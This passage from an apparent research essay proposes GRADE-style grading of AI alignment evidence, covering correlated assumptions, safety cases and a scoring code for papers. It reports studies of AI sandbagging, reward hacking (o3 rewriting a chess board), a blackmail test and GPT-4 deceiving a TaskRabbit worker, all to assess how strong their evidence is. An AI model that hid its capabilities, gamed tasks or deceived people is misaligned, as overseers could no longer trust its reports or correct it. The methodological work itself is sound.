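0.8 × 1/1,025 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.101, or about 10%.

That is about a hundred times the risk that someone would calculate by treating the papers as independent.

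| Papers | Risk if independent | Risk if all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 37% |
| 3 | 11% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 10.0% |

With few papers, the shared assumption makes little difference. As papers accumulate, the calculation that treats them as independent approaches certainty, while the true risk stays above 10%. Correlated errors similarly limit the effective number of papers.

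Testing the assumption would reduce the risk far more than writing another paper that relies on it. If new evidence raised the assumption's chance of being true from 80% to 95%, the risk would fall to 2.6%. The risk would also fall, to about 3%, if five papers relied on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, and each assumption had a fixed 80% chance of being true.

Trusting every AI-written paper less would only delay the problem. Suppose readers let each paper multiply the odds of safety by 1.1 instead of 2. Ten papers would leave the estimated risk at a cautious 28%, but a hundred, which agents could produce quickly, would bring it below 0.01%, even if they all shared the same untested assumption.

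An agent could also select a few key papers for people to review, but the reviewers would then depend on its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a small set of new studies that capture what a larger literature has found. The better a second agent could predict the literature's conclusions from this set, the higher the set would score. People would have less to check, but a set that reproduced the literature's shared mistakes would also score well.

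The paper's other suggestions include using networks of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, and testing whether agents can forecast correlated events. The paper doesn't measure how correlated alignment research is, but its central argument holds whatever the exact figures are, because more papers can't reduce a doubt that none of them addresses.

### What would grading look like?

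Much alignment research appears in preprints, blog posts and social media threads. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI scheming and found that, as far as they could tell, none of the main experimental papers they discussed had been formally peer reviewed. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, which relied heavily on impressive anecdotes until Herb Terrace systematically analysed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim.

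GRADE rates how researchers obtained a result, so a GRADE-style system wouldn't need to mark a study down for appearing on a forum. A forum post with full data, code and a control condition could rate higher than a published paper without them. Posts that leave out their methods would be harder to rate, and a model might treat the missing details too harshly or too leniently, as models do with medical trials.

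GRADE's starting level would need rethinking for alignment research. GRADE starts randomised trials at high certainty because they protect against confounding. An alignment researcher can avoid confounding more easily, by running the same model thousands of times with and without one sentence in its prompt. Many experiments would therefore start at "high" even though they were poor guides to how models behave in use. Reviewers would then have to rely mainly on GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty to distinguish strong evidence from weak.

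| GRADE concern | What it could mean in alignment research | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | No proper control, or a measure that counts innocent behaviour as misconduct | Researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did |
| Inconsistency | Unexplained differences between models or tests | Requiring novelty led to a safer method for power seeking but not for sycophancy |
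| Indirectness | A small model, an artificial scenario or a substitute measure | A test of blackmail left the model no other way to reach its goal |
| Imprecision | Too few runs or cases | The comparison with and without a literature survey had one run of each |
| Publication bias | Missing negative results, or striking examples picked from long transcripts | Someone publishes one alarming conversation without saying how many were harmless |

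The wrong-answer experiment concerned sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the result might instead reflect models' tendency to follow instructions. They also criticise a study of models that cheated at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is clearly a hack, but the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these may just have been bad moves.

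Indirectness would probably lower more ratings than any other problem. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) also identifies low ecological validity as a weakness of scheming experiments, meaning their conditions don't resemble real use. The same concern applies to reassuring results. If a method makes a model with 3 billion parameters more honest on a benchmark, that result is indirect evidence about how a far larger model would behave when working unsupervised for a week.

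Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as an independent source. Ten papers from ten teams may test the same model on the same benchmark with the same AI judge. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a small group of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers that report scheming. Reviewers could record the model, benchmark, judge and main assumptions behind each result, so that a reader or program could group papers that share them.

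GRADE has no obvious place for theoretical arguments, such as the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would benefit from gaining power. This argument has no sample size or confidence interval, and restating it twenty times doesn't make it stronger. Reviewers could still check whether each step follows from the last, and whether the assumptions fit the systems that developers build.

One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, with an explicit argument for every link. It also lists claims that would undermine the evidence if they were true. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly traces a top-level safety goal down to the research that supports it. In the ten-paper example, a safety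 case could show that all ten papers rest on one untested assumption, though it wouldn't by itself show how likely that assumption is to be true.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, which seems to be the closest existing proposal to a grading system. Reviewers score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, such as full reporting, independent verification and a clear account of uncertainty. The code is meant to make claims easier for outsiders to check and challenge, and it doesn't certify that an AI system is safe.

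In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main result. With so few papers, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. Nine of the ten included a substantial discussion of limitations.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers with the full code. A second person scored three of them, and the two scorers' agreement was substantial (a weighted kappa of 0.79), though this figure is based on only 24 ratings. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every research area, but the published averages reach 1 out of 2 in two areas. Only full reporting and uncertainty accounting scored zero in every area.

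The code differs from GRADE because it scores individual papers instead of everything known about a question, so ten papers could all score well and still share an assumption. It also rewards practices such as giving a dataset a permanent identifier, which helps other researchers but doesn't protect the result from bias, a problem medical quality scales also had. Navaie acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether higher-scoring papers are more likely to be right.

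### Would grading bury early warnings?

Early evidence of a new danger is usually weak. It may be one strange conversation or an experiment in an artificial setting, and a strict grader would rate it low or very low. If agents then sorted their survey by rating, they might never investigate the danger. That could be a serious omission in a field that tries to prevent harms before they happen.

Rating each claim instead of each paper would help. A single well-documented case can make it highly certain that a model is able to deceive someone, but it provides almost no evidence of how often models do so in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues quote a report of one deception experiment, in which the researchers called their single example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. A survey that rated claims about capability and frequency separately could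 keep the warning without exaggerating it.

Warnings whose evidence hasn't been graded also cause problems. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the web browsing for the model, and that the full transcript isn't public. Retellings often omit these details. Repeated citation can make such an anecdote seem like established fact, and if critics later expose its flaws, people may trust the next warning less.

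The amount of evidence required can also depend on how people will use a claim. Navaie asks researchers doing exploratory work only to label their conjectures, keep a simple record of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure need independent replication or deliberate attempts to break the result, and claims used to justify releasing a system must meet nearly the whole code. Under these rules, a researcher could publish an early warning quickly, while a company would need much stronger evidence to declare its system safe.

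This unequal treatment is reasonable when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. It becomes a problem if people forget that the warnings met a lower standard and treat them as firm evidence. Summerfield and colleagues want stricter methods because they take the risks seriously, and *Scheming in the wild* concludes that the research seems to point to worrying behaviour despite its flaws.

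A danger can also deserve high priority when the evidence for it is rated low. A survey could record the certainty of the evidence, how serious the danger would be, and what experiment would settle the question. For the failures that Chen and colleagues studied, an agent could treat "low certainty, never repeated" as a reason to run a half-hour test. No such test can show whether a much more capable model would deceive its overseers, so developers may have to act on a warning of such deception while the evidence is still weak.
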